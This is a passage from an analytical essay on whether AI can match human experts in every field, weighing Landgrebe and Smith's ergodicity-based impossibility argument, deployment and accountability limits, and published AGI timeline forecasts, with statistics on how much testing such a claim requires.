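Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim to have found such a barrier. They argue that mathematics makes it impossible for AI to equal human intelligence in general. In outline:

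1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can do only what a mathematical model tells it to do.
4. So a computer can't reproduce human intelligence as a whole.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith say that a computer could simulate a brain if somebody had the right equations and starting conditions, but that nobody can obtain these for about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They don't claim that the mind is more than physical. They also reject an argument based on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. They point out that the theorem shows that suitable settings exist, not that training will find them. They are right, so the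 theorem doesn't prove that AI will match experts.

Their second premise relies on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one case equals the average over all cases at one time. Their example of a process without this property is a gambler whose wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a gambler who plays for a long time gets about as many bad rounds as good ones, so the typical growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a typical gambler who began with £1,000 has about £5, even though the average over all possible gamblers is about £131,500.

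A machine learning model's results in training indicate how it will perform later only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from a different distribution, so no set of examples can be adequate.

This shows that a good record doesn't guarantee future success, but it doesn't show that the machine will fail. Experts also learn from past cases, and a new kind of financial crisis can make an economist's forecast wrong as easily as a model's. Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that experts won't have much skill to match where the environment contains no stable regularities. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that people handle new situations in a way no machine can. The mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish that claim, but experiments can test it.

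In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) makes two other objections. First, Landgrebe and Smith consider the kinds of mathematical model that people know about, and there may be others. Second, a machine doesn't need a perfect model of a brain to do what people do. It may get equally good results by a different method, just as a self-driving car can be safer than human drivers without being perfectly safe. The second objection matters most for expert judgment, because experts' own judgments are far from perfect.

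An earlier claim by Landgrebe and Smith was easier to test. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that no program could emulate human behaviour in dialogue. Since then, ordinary judges have failed to tell language models from people in conversations of up to 15 minutes, and AMIE has questioned real patients about their symptoms. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a limited conversation is only a small part of human dialogue, but the results still count against the claim that emulating such behaviour was mathematically impossible.

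Landgrebe and Smith dismiss much of the evidence for AI's progress because models may have seen the test questions in training. They cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The audit found that models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory, which could make scores too high. But it also found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model kept failing. Some of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low.

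Memorised answers also can't explain results on new material, such as unpublished physics problems or live conversations with strangers. But in fields that change quickly, a model that learned from old examples may fall behind experts who keep up. To avoid this, the model would have to keep learning, which is difficult but possible.

### Slow feedback and slow deployment

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more moderate view and expect AI to transform work over decades, as electricity did. A developer can improve a chess program by having it play millions of games against itself, but can't run millions of school reforms. In fields where mistakes can do serious harm, a system has to gain experience gradually, starting with a few cases under close supervision. Organisations then need time to change their rules and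 habits before they can use it widely.

Slow feedback, unlike slow deployment, can make a machine's judgment worse. If a policy takes five years to show results, ten rounds of trial and correction take 50 years. But experts also learn badly from slow feedback, so machines may have a lower standard to reach. Machines are at a disadvantage mainly where people can learn from a few cases and models need many. Amodei accepts that models need far more examples in their initial training than people do, though he thinks they learn well from material that a user gives them during a task.

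Slow deployment, by contrast, only delays the use of good judgment. A hospital may take years to approve a system that diagnoses patients as well as its physicians do. Patel suspects that people sometimes blame slow deployment when AI actually lacks the ability. An AI can read a company's files in minutes, and an employer can run many copies of one that has proved reliable, so it should be easier to bring into a business than a new employee. Companies still hire people, which he takes as a sign that AI can't yet do the work.

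Amodei answered that large companies adopt even Anthropic's programming tool, which is easy to install, months later than small ones because of legal checks and security permissions. Both explanations can be true. Low use of AI in a field is therefore weak evidence that AI judges badly there, and a direct comparison with experts is better evidence. In Epoch's tests, for example, models showed poor judgment in work that nobody was preventing them from doing.

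Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events, because chance limits how accurate anyone's forecasts can be. That limit would not prevent AI from matching trained people.

### Roles that need an accountable person

Some decisions need someone who can be held accountable for them. A patient can sue a surgeon, a regulator can ban an auditor from practising, and voters can remove a minister. None of these would be much of a punishment for a language model, so people may keep such roles however good AI becomes. Turner made this kind of argument about journal editors.

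This argument is about who should be allowed to decide, not who judges better. Even if an AI system reached the same verdict as the best judge in every case, the law could still require a human judge. An organisation can also let a machine decide because it is cheap, even if it doesn't match expert judgment.

Accountability doesn't always require a person to make each decision. Waymo's passengers have no driver to hold responsible, but they can sue the company. A hospital could accept responsibility for an AI system in the same way. Holding an institution responsible works less well where people are entitled to have another person consider their case. A prisoner seeking parole may reasonably want a person to decide, even if a machine predicts reoffending more accurately. Tests of accuracy can't settle whether the machine should make that decision.

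Keeping machines out of a role can also limit how well they judge, because developers get less feedback. A court or hospital could reduce this problem by recording the machine's verdict before the expert decides, then comparing the two while acting only on the expert's. This would provide evidence about the machine's judgment, but it would not show what happens after a decision that only the machine would have made.

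### Forecasts and the questions behind them

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts that come closest to the question of every field. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

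- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

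These dates leave out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. If an expert held exactly the median views, the overall chance by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It would reach 50% around 2057 or 2058, when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, assuming a straight line between the published figures.

The definition is also stricter than matching a typical expert, since the system must beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation. But the system can still fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and those could be the ones that need the most judgment.

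In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their questions were about what AI will be able to do rather than what it will be allowed to do. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told respondents to ignore any advantage people have just from being human, such as being eligible for a jury, and to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt.

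Forecasters on the website Metaculus have considered a long adversarial Turing test, the one in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet. The table compares the questions.

| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
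| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 |
| Metaculus forecasters | A computer passes the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet by the end of 2029 | 85% chance |

Much of the variation in these dates arises because the forecasts cover different milestones. The Metaculus date is the earliest because its milestone, passing as human in conversation, doesn't require professional skill. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, predicts when another narrow milestone will be reached: an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. An early date for that milestone is little evidence of when AI will match experts in nursing or law.

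The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the events are nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better can also do every occupation. Yet the researchers' median forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Perhaps "every task" made them think of separate technical problems, while "every occupation" reminded them of surgeons and priests. Whatever the reason, the medians are too sensitive to wording to be treated as precise.

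The forecasters also differ. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the institute's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament in a given year. That is good evidence that they can forecast world politics fairly soon ahead, but weaker evidence that they can forecast technology in 2050. Amodei knows much more about current models, but he also sells them. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" by about 2036, but he defined that outcome less exactly than the institute defined its own.

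### How earlier forecasts fared

Early forecasts of AI were often far too optimistic. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Turing's prediction for the year 2000 was much less ambitious, but convincing results on his test came about 25 years after that.

More recent forecasts have often been too cautious, or at least unstable. In the researchers' survey, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to predict the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, the research group METR reported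 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' predictions are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling roughly every seven months. Yet the median expert didn't expect eight hours, slightly more than one further doubling, until 2030. The two medians may come from different people, or the experts may have expected progress to slow abruptly. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028. These are all software tasks, so the rapid progress doesn't show that forecasters have been too cautious about open-ended work.

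Forecasts also follow recent news. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the tracked forecasters moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everybody who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. Changes by individuals are easier to interpret than changes in a group's forecast, which, according to the same post, can shift just because different people take part. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. When so many people move together, they are probably reacting to the same events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

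### What "every field" demands of the evidence

Even excellent results in many occupations would leave room for failures elsewhere. Suppose testers chose 44 occupations at random, the number in GDPval, and AI matched the experts in all of them. If a share f of all occupations were ones where AI fails, the chance of missing every failure would be about (1 − f)⁴⁴. Testers can rule out any value of f that makes this chance less than 5%, so the highest share that remains possible is:

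f = 1 − 0.05^(1/44) ≈ 6.6%

At 95% confidence, AI could therefore still fail in up to about 6.6% of occupations, or about 53 if there were 800. To lower that limit to 1%, testers would have to examine 299 occupations without finding a failure, assuming an unlimited number to sample from. If AI failed in only one of the 800, they would have to examine 760 to have a 95% chance of including it.

The occupations in actual tests are not a random sample. OpenAI chose the occupations in GDPval mainly for their total wages and digital work, so the 6.6% limit wouldn't apply even if AI had a perfect record on them. Fields with written records and clear standards are easier both to test and to train AI on, so tests probably over-represent the fields where AI does best.

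Testing many fields also makes it more likely that at least one test will miss a real match. Suppose AI matched experts in all 44 GDPval occupations, and an equivalence test in each had an 80% chance of detecting the match. If the tests were independent, the chance of passing all 44 would be 0.8⁴⁴, or about 1 in 18,000. For a 95% chance of passing them all, each test would need about a 99.9% chance of detecting a match. That takes far more cases per occupation than the five in GDPval's published set.

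An AI's skill also varies between tasks within an occupation, so an AI that matches auditors on one task may fail on another. If each of 800 occupations required ten distinct kinds of judgment, there would be 8,000 kinds in total, and succeeding at one kind in each of 44 occupations would cover about 0.5% of them.
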